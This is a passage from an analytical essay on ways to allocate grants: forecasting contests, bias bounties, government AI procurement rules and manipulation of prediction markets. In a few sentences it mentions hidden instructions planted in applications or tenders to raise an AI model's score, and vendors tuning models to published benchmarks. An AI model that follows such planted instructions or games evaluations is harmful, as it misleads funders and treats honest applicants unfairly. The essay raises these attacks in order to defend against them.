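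The contest scored entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and result, so lower scores were better. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the winner, David Gasquez, scored 0.016, the next two entrants scored 0.0173 and 0.018, and the last-placed entry scored 0.034. The chief technology officer of Pond, the platform that hosted the contest, estimated that random guessing would score about 0.04.

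On those figures, the winner cut the error by 60%, but no funder would choose between a model and random guesses. A fairer comparison would be with an equal split, which requires no data. If the scores refer to shares of the pool, the error of an equal split is the standard deviation of the shares that projects received, so Gitcoin could easily calculate it from its published results.

The 0.04 suggests how an equal split would have scored, but the estimate depends on what "random" meant. If it meant assigning the real shares to projects at random, the error would be the standard deviation of the shares multiplied by the square root of two, because the guesses vary as much as the results do. An equal split's error would be the standard deviation alone, about 0.028. The winner would still beat that comfortably, but the last-placed entry would have done worse than an equal split, which ignores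 the applications. If Pond's officer meant a model that gives every project the same amount, an equal split would score 0.04 and the winner's lead would be unchanged.

A harder baseline would give each returning project the share it received last time, and each new project the average for newcomers. Weather forecasters use a similar test, comparing their models with the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. This baseline matters because the leading models relied heavily on data from past rounds, including the number of contributors and the amount per contributor. *GG23 Predictive Funding with the Omniacs.DAO* describes the runner-up's method, which averaged each project's past funding, used a language model to turn the project's description into numbers, and trained a standard algorithm on the result, all in under 24 hours. The retrospective doesn't compare the models with last round's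 shares, so it is unclear how much they improved on simply repeating those shares.

Omniacs.DAO's post also reported an interim score of 0.0425, which led the board at the time but was slightly worse than Pond's figure for guesswork. The team's final score was 0.0173. The team may have improved its model, or the interim and final boards may have used different data. Either way, an official watching the interim board would have had a poor idea of how good the leader was.

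The entrants were predicting what donors and Gitcoin's matching formula would pay, so even a perfect score would not have measured merit. The contest would have rewarded a model for correctly predicting that a popular but ineffective project would get too much money.

### Forecasting bots against professionals

Contests look strongest when outcomes are factual and known quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest for AI systems that research questions and state probabilities without human help. In the round that opened in January 2026, 173 bots answered up to 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside builders competed for $50,000. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

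Metaculus chose a team of leading bots by their results on the other questions, then compared the team's combined forecast with that of the professionals. The bots scored 1.25 points worse on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 worse to 2.37 better). In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had lost by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

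The contest was less successful at finding the best bot. GreeneiBot2 came first with an average score of 18.9, measured against the other bots, with an interval from 15.2 to 22.6. The tenth-placed bot averaged 13.9, with an interval from 9.2 to 18.6. All ten intervals overlap. A sponsor who had to pick one bot would have had little reason to insist on the winner, although overlap alone doesn't prove that two bots are equally good, particularly when they answered the same questions. The contest used almost 300 questions, whereas the foundation would have 50 verdicts.

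The ranking rule also affected the results. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which rewards those that answer more questions. One bot, futuresearch, had an average good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Metaculus defends the rule by arguing that a high average over a few questions may be luck. That is reasonable, but it means a bot's rank depends partly on whether it kept running.

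Metaculus has a better baseline than most contests. It enters its own plain bots, which each give a commercial language model some news and the same short prompt. One of these bots came first in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the second quarter. A sponsor who hired the best outside builder in early 2025 would have paid for a bot that a single prompt could beat. By spring 2026, only one plain bot reached the top 20 and none reached the top ten, so outside builders were by then adding something the language model alone did not provide.

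Combining bots' forecasts helped up to a point. The top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed them by roughly 2. Larger teams did worse than these because they included weaker bots. The results suggest that a funder should combine a few of the best models without worrying about their exact ranking, though Metaculus warns that the differences among small teams are mostly noise.

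### A fairness score that anyone could satisfy

The recidivism contest also offered prizes for fairness, and these went badly wrong. The National Institute of Justice didn't want models that wrongly marked Black parolees as likely to reoffend more often than white parolees. It treated any probability of 0.5 or more as a forecast that the person would be rearrested. It then calculated each group's false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the model had nonetheless marked. The score to maximise was

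(1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR_Black − FPR_white|)

where FPR is the false positive rate.

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.190 and false positive rates of 6% for Black parolees and 4% for white ones. Its fairness score is 0.810 × 0.98, or about 0.794. Its builder then lowers every probability above 0.4999 to 0.4999. This makes the forecasts slightly less accurate, raising the Brier score to, say, 0.191. But the model no longer flags anyone as likely to reoffend, so both false positive rates are zero, the penalty disappears, and the fairness score rises to 0.809.

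Mohler and Porter tested capping on the real data and found that it did at least as well as several more serious methods of balancing the two groups. It lost little accuracy because only about 30% of people were rearrested in the first year, so few had a predicted chance of rearrest above one half. They then used the cap in their own entry for women and placed first, third and second in the three fairness rounds. Wheeler (2022), another prizewinner, wrote in *New paper* that he and his partner Gio Circo had done the same thing, and advised being careful about what one asks for.

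The winning forecasts were no fairer as a result. Two people whom the original model scored at 55% and 90% both ended up at 49.99%, so a parole officer with limited places on a support programme could no longer tell who needed one most. If the officer ignored the cutoff and took the people with the highest scores, any racial imbalance further down the list would remain.

In its summary of the results, the National Institute of Justice noted that winners had much smaller penalties than other entrants and suggested that fairness had improved along with accuracy. Capping forecasts below 50% is a simpler explanation for at least some of the winners' small penalties. White and colleagues' demographic models also had no penalty, because they gave nobody a chance as high as 50%.

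A grant foundation could easily make this mistake. If it funds 200 of its 1,000 applications, a well-calibrated model will give most of them well under a 50% chance, so a fairness test with a 50% cutoff would cover very few decisions. The foundation should instead take each model's top 200, the applications it would fund, and compare how often the model leaves out good applications from different groups. Builders could still find ways around that test, but they couldn't pass it with a model that approves nobody.

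### Leaked answers and unused winners

The contest's data was also flawed. The software company SAS, one of the winners, reported that some variables revealed the outcomes the models were supposed to predict. According to Jegede and colleagues, SAS found the problem in employment and drug-test records, which seemed to describe people's status when officials compiled the data in about 2020, years after release. Someone with a long series of drug tests had probably stayed out of trouble long enough to take them. A parole officer making a prediction wouldn't have that information. SAS thought that any top model must owe its success to this leak, and advised against using any of those models.

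Organisers withheld these variables from the test data in the first round and added them for the second. In the table above, the winners' lead over the demographic models rises from about 10% in the first year to 17% or 18% in the second. Information about how people behaved on parole would have improved the forecasts even without the leak, so the leak may explain only part of the increase. Still, because of the leak, the first-year results are the safest guide to what the contest achieved.

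Even if the dataset had been clean, arrests would have been a flawed outcome to predict. Jegede and colleagues point out that Georgia supervises people more closely if its existing tool rates them as risky, and closer supervision leads to more arrests. A model that learns from those arrests may partly be predicting how closely the state watches people. The contest's scoring couldn't reveal this, because every entrant was trying to match the same arrest records.

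The Institute did learn about several of these faults, because it made each winner write a paper before collecting the prize. Jegede and colleagues found that seven of the 26 winning papers questioned the reliability or usefulness of the results. The audit trail worked as supporters promise, but late. While the contest was running, a team that noticed the leak could gain by using it and had no reward for reporting it.

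The Institute published the papers and brought the winners together for an online symposium in December 2021, but it did not then pick a model. In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) treat all the winners as equal because their scores often differed only in the fifth or sixth decimal place. They conclude that simple models did practically as well as complex ones and encourage corrections departments to repeat the exercise with their own data. They also maintain that the contest met its aim of improving understanding of what contributes to recidivism.

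That may be a fair return for a research agency. It would be awkward for a public body that ran a contest to choose a model, because it would be left with a large prize bill and advice to use something simpler. GG23 has had a milder version of the same problem. When Gitcoin's retrospective proposed reusing the winning model to simulate future rounds, one reader replied that he had seen no demand for simulated rounds and thought the real test was whether anyone would pay for one.

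Organisers can do better by making entrants supply the baselines. *Crowdsourced assessment of common genetic contribution to predicting anti-TNF treatment response* describes a contest to predict which arthritis patients would fail to respond to a class of drugs. To test whether genetic data helped, the organisers asked teams in the later phase to submit their full model, a version that used only clinical facts, and 100 versions in which randomly chosen genetic markers replaced the ones the team had picked. If the full model can't beat the other versions, the genetic data add nothing. The foundation could ask each builder for a version that uses only the applicant's institution, budget and past awards. If that version scored as well as the one that used the whole proposal, the foundation would know that the full model was mostly ranking applicants by reputation.

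### Paying people to find the faults

A bounty rewards people for telling the organiser about a problem, which the recidivism contest discouraged. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws. A bias bounty pays them to report unfair treatment by an AI system.

Twitter ran an early bounty in the summer of 2021 for finding faults in the algorithm that had cropped pictures in users' feeds. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland. He generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to see which changes made the algorithm rate a face as more worth showing. The algorithm tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found different faults, including a preference for English over Arabic script in images with text.

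For a few thousand dollars, Twitter got reports of specific faults that other people could reproduce. It did not learn how often the algorithm cropped real users unfairly, because Kulynych had searched for the conditions that produced the worst behaviour. It also could not tell whether a rival algorithm would have been better, because nobody had searched one for the same faults with the same effort.

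Bounties therefore suit a later stage than contests. Once a contest has produced a shortlist, the foundation could publish each model's decisions on old applications and pay people who find serious errors, before it commits any grant money. One proven fault could be enough to disqualify a model, for example if a hidden instruction in an application reliably raises that application's score. Finding no faults would be weaker evidence, since the reward might have been too small or few people might have looked.

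Organisers should also offer a bounty for finding flaws in the contest itself. A few thousand dollars for the first team to report a leak or a trivial way of passing the fairness test might have kept the National Institute of Justice from awarding prizes for both. The bounty would have to compete with what a team could win by keeping quiet, and one of the contest's winning teams collected $140,000. Organisers could reduce that temptation by inviting teams to look for flaws in the data and scoring formula for a few weeks before announcing the prizes, when no team yet has a lead to protect.

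A sponsor could also pay for a better baseline. White, Rief and colleagues suggest that future contests reward simplicity as well as accuracy. For example, a sponsor could publish the winning score and offer a prize for the simplest method that comes within a stated distance of it. If a regression on nine facts can match model A, the foundation will want to know before it pays to run A on a thousand applications.

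## The case for leaving the choice to accountable officials

After its contest, the National Institute of Justice left corrections departments to choose their own models. Supporters of ordinary public authority think the choice belongs with such departments. They want an official to test models, choose one using written criteria, and give rejected applicants reasons and a way to appeal. If the model does badly, the public can find out who approved it and demand that person's dismissal.

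### What a price leaves out

The foundation's trustees cannot learn from trading whether they ought to favour neglected fields. Hanson would leave such questions to elected representatives, and Deep Funding leaves them to its jurors and committee. A market therefore still depends on someone with the authority to decide them, and supporters of leaving the choice to officials would rather that person held a public post with a published remit.

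Critics also object that influence in a market depends on money, even when nobody cheats. Traders who forecast badly lose influence, but a small charity that knows its field well and has nothing to stake still can't gain any. In a public consultation, the charity could at least write a letter that an official had to read.

The argument about reasons is probably the strongest. Suppose the foundation rejects the charity because its YES token closed at 14p. That price combines the trades of people who may have had different reasons and don't have to disclose them. If an official writes instead that the budget left out staff costs, the charity can point to the page where those costs appear.

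This objection applies to opaque models as well as markets. An official who adopts model A may not know why it gave the charity a 14% chance, and a language model's explanation of its own score can be plausible but fail to describe the real cause. The official can still ask a person to decide the disputed case from scratch.

Hearing appeals takes staff, though. If one in ten of the 800 rejected applicants appeals, someone has to read 80 cases, when the jury had time for only 50. The foundation would also have to hold back money for successful appeals or withdraw grants it had already awarded.

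A foundation that relied on appeals would learn about good projects its model had missed but not about bad ones it had funded, since nobody appeals against a grant they should not have received. It would therefore still need a random check.

### What governments require before a model decides

In the United States, the main rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the model's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to education, housing, credit or a government programme. OMB presumes that deciding who gets a federal loan and detecting benefit fraud are high-impact uses.

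An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. The assessment must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process, a comparison the recidivism contest never made with Georgia's own risk score. A reviewer who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps, and a named person signs to accept the risk. The signature identifies someone who can be questioned later, which is much of what supporters of leaving the choice to officials want.

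A second memo from the same day, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing. For contracts advertised from the end of September 2025, agencies must test the systems on offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". They must also write contracts that let them keep testing afterwards. For independent evaluations, they must use their own data, as close as possible to real cases, and the vendor should not have access to it, just as contestants have no access to a contest's held-out data.

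The memo on use is looser. An agency without access to a model's code or data may query the model and observe its outputs, or it may send its test data to the vendor and accept the results the vendor returns. Querying the model directly is much safer, because a vendor that has seen the test cases can prepare for them.

In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* required contracts for language models to address "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May, and the Pentagon followed in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model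 or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Those documents may help an agency rule out a model, but they won't show whether the model would choose the right applicants.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the federal government, then introduced a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause gives the government the right to run automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend its use at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially worsens the model's performance or weakens its safeguards. This reporting requirement matters because a vendor can update a model after it has passed the agency's tests.

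GSA also runs USAi, a free service launched in August 2025 that lets agencies try models before buying them. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. GSA's chief information officer told FedScoop that agencies can compare models head-to-head and see the scores. In March 2026, GSA announced that a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help it choose benchmarks and test models on real federal work. USAi resembles a contest without a prize or a binding result, but it is less open because GSA decides which models agencies can compare. One official described GSA's role as a ["curator of sorts"]. An agency that wanted to use a model to award grants would still need to test it on grant applications.

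The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates by listing high-risk uses. These include deciding who gets into a school or university and, for public authorities, assessing people's eligibility for essential benefits. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the supplier must manage its risks, document it and assess whether it complies with the Act. The public body using the system has its own duties, which overlap with the American ones.

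| | US federal agencies | Public bodies under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cases count | People and organisations | People |
| Before use | Test the system, assess its impact, obtain an internal review and a signature accepting the risk | Assess the effect on fundamental rights, notify the regulator and register the use |
| During use | Monitor results, train operators and keep human oversight | Monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it |
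| What the affected person gets | Human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Notice that the system is in use and, on request, an explanation of its role in the decision |

The Act set these duties to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Even when they apply, they may not help the foundation's rejected charity, because the listed benefits go to individuals. The American definition covers organisations, so a federal grant decision could qualify. However, OMB states that its memo creates no rights for the public, so an applicant who never got a human review could not sue based on the memo alone.

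Both sets of rules are mainly about whether a model is acceptable. A contest compares several models to find the most accurate, and an agency could use one to do the testing that OMB requires before purchase. The winning model would still need an impact assessment and a signature before it affected anyone's grant.

### How agencies get round the rules

American agencies can avoid the stricter duties in several ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer approves it, and people can opt out where possible. The officer can also waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Waivers are at least visible, since the agency must report each one to OMB and publish a summary.

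An agency's decision that a use was never high-impact is harder to notice. In August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). There can be little difference between supporting a decision and making it. If the foundation's model shortlists 250 applications and an officer reads only those, the officer makes the final choice, but the model alone has rejected the other 750.

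The Small Business Administration had a similar dispute with its inspector general over a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though its model could flag a loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and found that the agency had not convened its AI governance board, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Public oversight worked here, but only after the agency had begun the pilot.

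A shortage of staff could undermine the rules more than any exemption. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also quotes a customs official who wants to keep people involved. Rojas was talking about AI agents in general and would give them minimal privileges. But if an agency can't spare anyone to supervise a model, it will probably struggle to find people to hear appeals against the model's decisions.

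### Albania's appointed minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella the minister responsible for public procurement, promising tenders free of corruption. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society had built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). The government promoted it without an open competition in which other systems could have shown they were more accurate or harder to fool. If a single system did judge every tender, bidders would also have a single target for the hidden instructions that Buterin warned about.

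It is unclear how much Diella has decided. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated government announcement, the economy minister says the target for bringing AI into public procurement is the following autumn. This suggests that Albania had an AI minister for procurement before AI had much of a role in it. According to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, Diella has presented a plan for centralised purchasing in a video message, and Rama has announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join it.

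A year after Diella's appointment, the agency that built it was under investigation over an alleged tender-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls the minister a smokescreen for a plan to divert public money. The investigation concerns the agency, so it does not show that the model favoured a crooked bidder. But if the people who control a model's instructions and records are corrupt, they could influence every tender it handles.

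Diella also lacks accountability, the quality that supporters of officials value most. Dismissing it would punish nobody, so a bidder with a complaint needs to know which person is responsible. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) raises the same problem about the country's wider use of AI, asking who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Supporters of officials can fairly reply that Albania skipped the open comparison they would want, though supporters of markets can answer that an elected government was free to skip it.

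### Lobbying and tests that vendors can learn

Supporters of markets reply more broadly that officials have interests too, and that companies know which officials to lobby. GSA's contract clause gives some evidence of this. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the summer draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In the final version, GSA dropped most of the wording on "unbiased AI principles" and asked contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual. It also limited the decommissioning costs a contractor would owe after a termination for cause to 25% of the affected order.

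That shows companies influencing a rule, which is less than capture. Some of their objections were reasonable, and GSA also strengthened its power to suspend a model. The companies also commented in public, whereas a trader who moves a market price doesn't have to explain why. Still, vendors have the money and motive to comment on every draft, and the people their models will reject usually have neither.

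Officials may also exclude a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Early in 2026 the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company fell out with the Defense Department over how the military could use its model, according to Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Supporters of leaving the choice to officials can argue that an elected government is entitled to choose its suppliers and answers to voters for the choice. But someone who only wants the model that makes the best grant decisions loses a candidate for reasons unrelated to how well it makes them.

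Vendors can also game procurement tests by tuning a model to a published benchmark or reporting the scores that flatter it. Secret test data helps, but it becomes less secret if an agency reuses the same cases for every purchase. An agency that tests only before signing also gives the vendor little reason to keep improving the model, whereas builders in a market risk money on each new round of verdicts. OMB encourages regular retesting and contracts that pay for performance, which would make procurement more like a continuing contest.

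### Markets as advice, and the problem of rival lists

One compromise is to run a contest or market but leave the decision with officials. The *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* recommends this for grant rounds. A funder would run its usual process while model builders and traders tried to predict the result. The funder could then choose whichever of the three resulting lists of allocations best fitted its preferences.

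The extra lists can help keep officials honest. If a committee gives a project far more than the models predicted, someone should check whether a member had a reason to favour it. The check is weaker against long-standing favouritism, because a model trained on the committee's past awards will predict it too. The lists may also discourage fraud, since anyone who creates fake donors risks the organisers discarding the donors' list and using another.

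But the person choosing among the lists can favour friends too. Gitcoin's organisers admit that they have not finished designing a way to stop operators from picking the list that most favours "their known associates". Suppose a friend's project would get £20,000 under the committee's list, £50,000 under the winning model's and £30,000 under the market's. By choosing the model's list, an operator can get the friend £30,000 more than the committee would have awarded, without altering any figures, and can truthfully say that the model won an open contest.

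An operator with more lists to choose from can favour the friend's project more. Suppose the project's share of a £1 million pool varies independently from list to list, following a normal distribution with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the operator always picks the most generous list, the project gets on average about £8,500 more than the mean with three lists and about £15,400 more with ten.

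One remedy is to decide which list will count before anyone sees the amounts. But a rule with no exceptions would not deter cheats, because they would know which list to attack. The funder could instead use its normal list unless an independent investigator found fake accounts above a stated level, in which case it would switch to a substitute named in advance. Any other departure would need written reasons from someone with no ties to the projects that gained.

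The market also needs a fixed rule to keep its own prices from determining traders' payouts. Gitcoin's organisers propose to settle bets on the final allocations and to keep market prices as a possible fallback. If the funder adopted the market's list, traders would be paid according to the prices they had just set, however wrong. A market that advises officials should therefore settle bets on something the officials can't replace with its prices, such as the jury's verdicts on a random sample.

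## Whether an interested party can buy the result

The foundation awards grants according to token prices, so an applicant has a reason to buy its own YES tokens even if a jury's verdicts settle the bets. Supporters of markets reply that such an applicant overpays, and that better-informed traders will profit by selling to it, which will correct the price. Critics answer that an applicant who stands to win a grant can afford to overpay.

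Suppose the jury has a 15% chance of approving a project, and an application needs a price of about 40p to get funded. The applicant buys 10,000 YES tokens at an average of 27p, which lifts the price from 15p to just over 40p. The tokens are worth 15p each on average, so the applicant expects to lose 12p on each, or £1,200. If the purchase wins a £50,000 grant, that is cheap. In general, the attack pays if

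*G* > *q* × *n* × (*p* − *v*)

where *G* is what the applicant gains from the decision, *n* is the number of tokens it buys, *p* is the average price it pays, *v* is what a token is worth on average, and *q* is the chance that the trade counts. The jury reads only 50 of the 1,000 applications. If the foundation refunds trades on the rest, *q* is one in twenty and the expected loss falls from £1,200 to £60. Yeung and colleagues' bundles remove this discount, because a claim on an unread application pays nothing and the buyer gets no refund.

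The calculation assumes that 10,000 tokens are enough. If other traders sell whenever the price rises above 15p, the applicant has to keep buying and *n* grows. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether, and how soon, other traders would sell.

### Why supporters welcome manipulators

Hanson thinks manipulation can even help. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, he classes manipulators with noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with what an asset is worth. Noise traders lose money on average, so they attract informed traders who want to profit from them. One manipulative purchase may do harm if other traders don't adjust, but Hanson expects them to prepare for manipulators, and prices to be more accurate as a result.

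Hanson and Oprea (2009) modeled this argument in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. They started from the economist Albert Kyle's standard model of trading, in which informed traders hide among noise traders and the price responds to the total of all orders. They added a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target and minds more and more as the gap widens. The other traders don't know the target, but they have an expectation of it and discount the trading they expect from the manipulator. The average target therefore has no effect on prices. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading affects them, and it acts as noise.

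In the simplest version of Kyle's model, doubling the noise lets an informed trader place orders twice as large and earn twice as much, but the price ends up as accurate as before. Accuracy improves only if the higher profits lead people to gather more information. That seems plausible for a presidential election. In the grant example, though, the most that traders can expect to earn by correcting the price is the £1,200 that the applicant expects to lose, and to earn it someone has to read the application and put up money. AI models make the reading cheap, which helps the supporters' case, but someone still has to put up the money.

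### Attacks that other traders undid

The early experiments mostly support Hanson. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks, then cancelled them before the race. Racetrack odds depend on how much money is on each horse, so his bets visibly shortened the odds compared with those on similar horses he had left alone. A few people seem to have followed his bets, as they would if they took them as a sign of inside knowledge, but others bet the opposite way, and the net effect was close to zero. In his 1996 draft, Camerer reports the same result for $500 bets at a large track and $1,000 bets at a smaller one. Because he took his money back, the experiment tested whether a bet misleads other people, but couldn't test what happens when the attacker leaves the money in.

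*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a laboratory market that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran in 2006. An asset would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one amount it wouldn't pay and the other half learned the other, so between them they knew the answer. The experimenters then offered some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew that these traders wanted a higher price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

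A later experiment, *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, added observers who couldn't trade and had to forecast the asset's value from its price. Some traders earned a bonus for each observer they led to a chosen forecast. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate than when no one was offered the bonus.

Real election markets have mostly recovered from attacks too. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied two sudden sales of George W. Bush tokens on the betting site TradeSports in 2004. In October one investor drove the price from 54 to 10 within minutes, but about three minutes after the selling stopped, the drop was no longer statistically detectable. A smaller attack in September took about 45 minutes to fade. If the October seller had bought the tokens straight back, he or she would have lost more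 than a tenth of the money. But Rhode and Strumpf point out that the October attack got wide press coverage and used only $20,000, which made it a cheaper way to get publicity than a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, which would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf searched New York newspapers from 1880 to 1944, when party workers openly bet on elections, and found 19 accusations that someone had manipulated the odds. In presidential races, the odds generally returned to their earlier range within days. When they included races for governor and mayor, the effect of Democratic manipulation attempts lasted longer. A newspaper accusation doesn't prove manipulation, and real news may have moved some of the odds. Still, a grant market probably has more in common with betting on a mayoral race than on a presidential one.

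Rhode and Strumpf then tried to manipulate a market themselves. In 2000, one of them made 11 trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, using a digit of the Dow Jones index to decide which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of total volume. On average, other traders undid half of the price change within two hours and all of it within twelve. The exchange had two linked markets, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the parties' shares of it. When the experimenter traded in both at once, as someone with inside information would, the effect lasted about a day.

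### Attacks that lasted

*Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2016) examined two years of transactions by 6,300 accounts on Intrade, another betting site, in its market on the 2012 presidential race. Another version of the study (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) reported that one well-funded trader made a sustained and "modestly successful" attempt to manipulate the market, although its forecasts remained accurate overall.

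Modest success at manipulating prices matters much more in a grant market than in an election market. An election forecast can be a few points out and still be useful, because betting prices don't decide who takes office. If a foundation funds the top 200 applications, though, a few points can decide whether the application in 201st place gets a grant. Even if prices were accurate on average, grants could still go to applications whose backers paid to push them above the cut-off.

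Small pushes are also the ones that last. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, run on Manifold, where users at the time traded a platform currency they could convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to have their price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5, or left alone. The first two groups therefore started 10 points apart, and that gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

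| Time since the trade | Gap between the two groups, in percentage points | Share of the original gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 56% |

Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. When Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them with pushes of 4 points, spending an average of $15.72 per market. Traders reversed the pushes somewhat faster, but the gap remained on each of the six days for which they had full data.

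Their model offers two reasons why prices don't go all the way back. The first is caution. A trader who thinks a price is too high will bet against it, but only up to the amount they are willing to risk. In a simulation with 11 traders of equal wealth whose beliefs never changed, the price recovered only about 40% of a 5-point push. The second reason is that people learn from prices. If a trader gives the market price a weight of λ when forming a new opinion, then

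new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief

When λ is 0, the push changes nobody's opinion, and when λ is 1, everyone adopts the new price as their own opinion and the price never falls back. Few people learn from a jump from 54 to 10 with no news because it looks absurd, but a move from 35 to 40 looks like somebody's reasonable opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes lasted because they looked plausible, and think a determined manipulator could do better by trading repeatedly and varying the amounts.

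Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their result with Camerer's, where the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Racegoers see many similar races and may broadly agree on what the odds should be. Camerer also cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place.

Deck and colleagues produced the worst failure by designing a market to favour the attacker. An asset would be worth either 100 or 0, and each of eight traders got a private hint that was right two times in three. Each hint of 100 doubles the odds of that outcome, and each hint of 0 halves them. Six hints for and two against therefore give odds of 16 to 1, so a price that combined everyone's information would be about 94. Other participants, called forecasters, watched the trading and invested according to what they thought the asset was worth.

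The attacker knew the true value and held a third of the money in the market. The experimenters paid attackers based on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong outcome, and nothing for their trading. Average prices had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the price that full information implied in two sessions without attackers, and 0.02 in the session with attackers. The investments of forecasters who had never taken part in such an experiment had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, which is worse than chance.

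The attackers also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods they were active in, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their money. Knowing the answer probably helped the attackers. An applicant may have the same advantage, since it knows its project's weaknesses better than any outside trader. The experiment had only one session of each kind, so another group of traders might have coped better. But Hanson's argument depends on manipulators losing money, and the experiment shows that they don't always do so.

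### When other traders push back

The studies differ in what the other traders knew and in how much money the attacker had.

| Study | What other traders knew | Money behind the attack | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter's laboratory market | Some traders wanted a higher price | Ordinary traders' funds, plus a bonus for a higher median price | Others allowed for it |
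| Rhode and Strumpf, Iowa | Nothing about the attacks | About 2% of all trading | Gone within 12 hours on average |
| Rasooly and Rozzi, Manifold | Nothing about the attacks | Enough to move each price 5 points once | 56% left after 60 days |
| Deck and colleagues' laboratory market | An attacker might be present and might push either way | A third of the cash | Prices lost their information |

A market resists manipulation better if traders know that a manipulator is present and what it wants. Chen, Gao and colleagues studied traders who have something to gain outside the market. They found that if others aren't sure whether a large outside incentive exists, traders can't establish trust, and a trade no longer reveals what the trader knows. Hanson and Oprea, by contrast, found that uncertainty about the manipulator can improve prices, but their model relies on separate informed traders who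 profit from the manipulator. If the trader with the best information also has the outside incentive, the others may not know enough to correct the price.

In a grant market, everyone knows that an applicant wants the price on its own proposal to rise. But if accounts don't carry real names, traders can't tell whether a purchase came from the applicant or from someone who read the proposal and liked it.

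Independent forecasts can also help protect a price from manipulation. On Manifold, traders reversed 47% of the push within a week if the same question was on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 23% if it wasn't, although the difference was only weakly significant. The foundation could provide similar forecasts by running a scored contest alongside the market and publishing the models' entries. A trader who saw a price of 40p beside three forecasts of about 15% would have a reason to sell.

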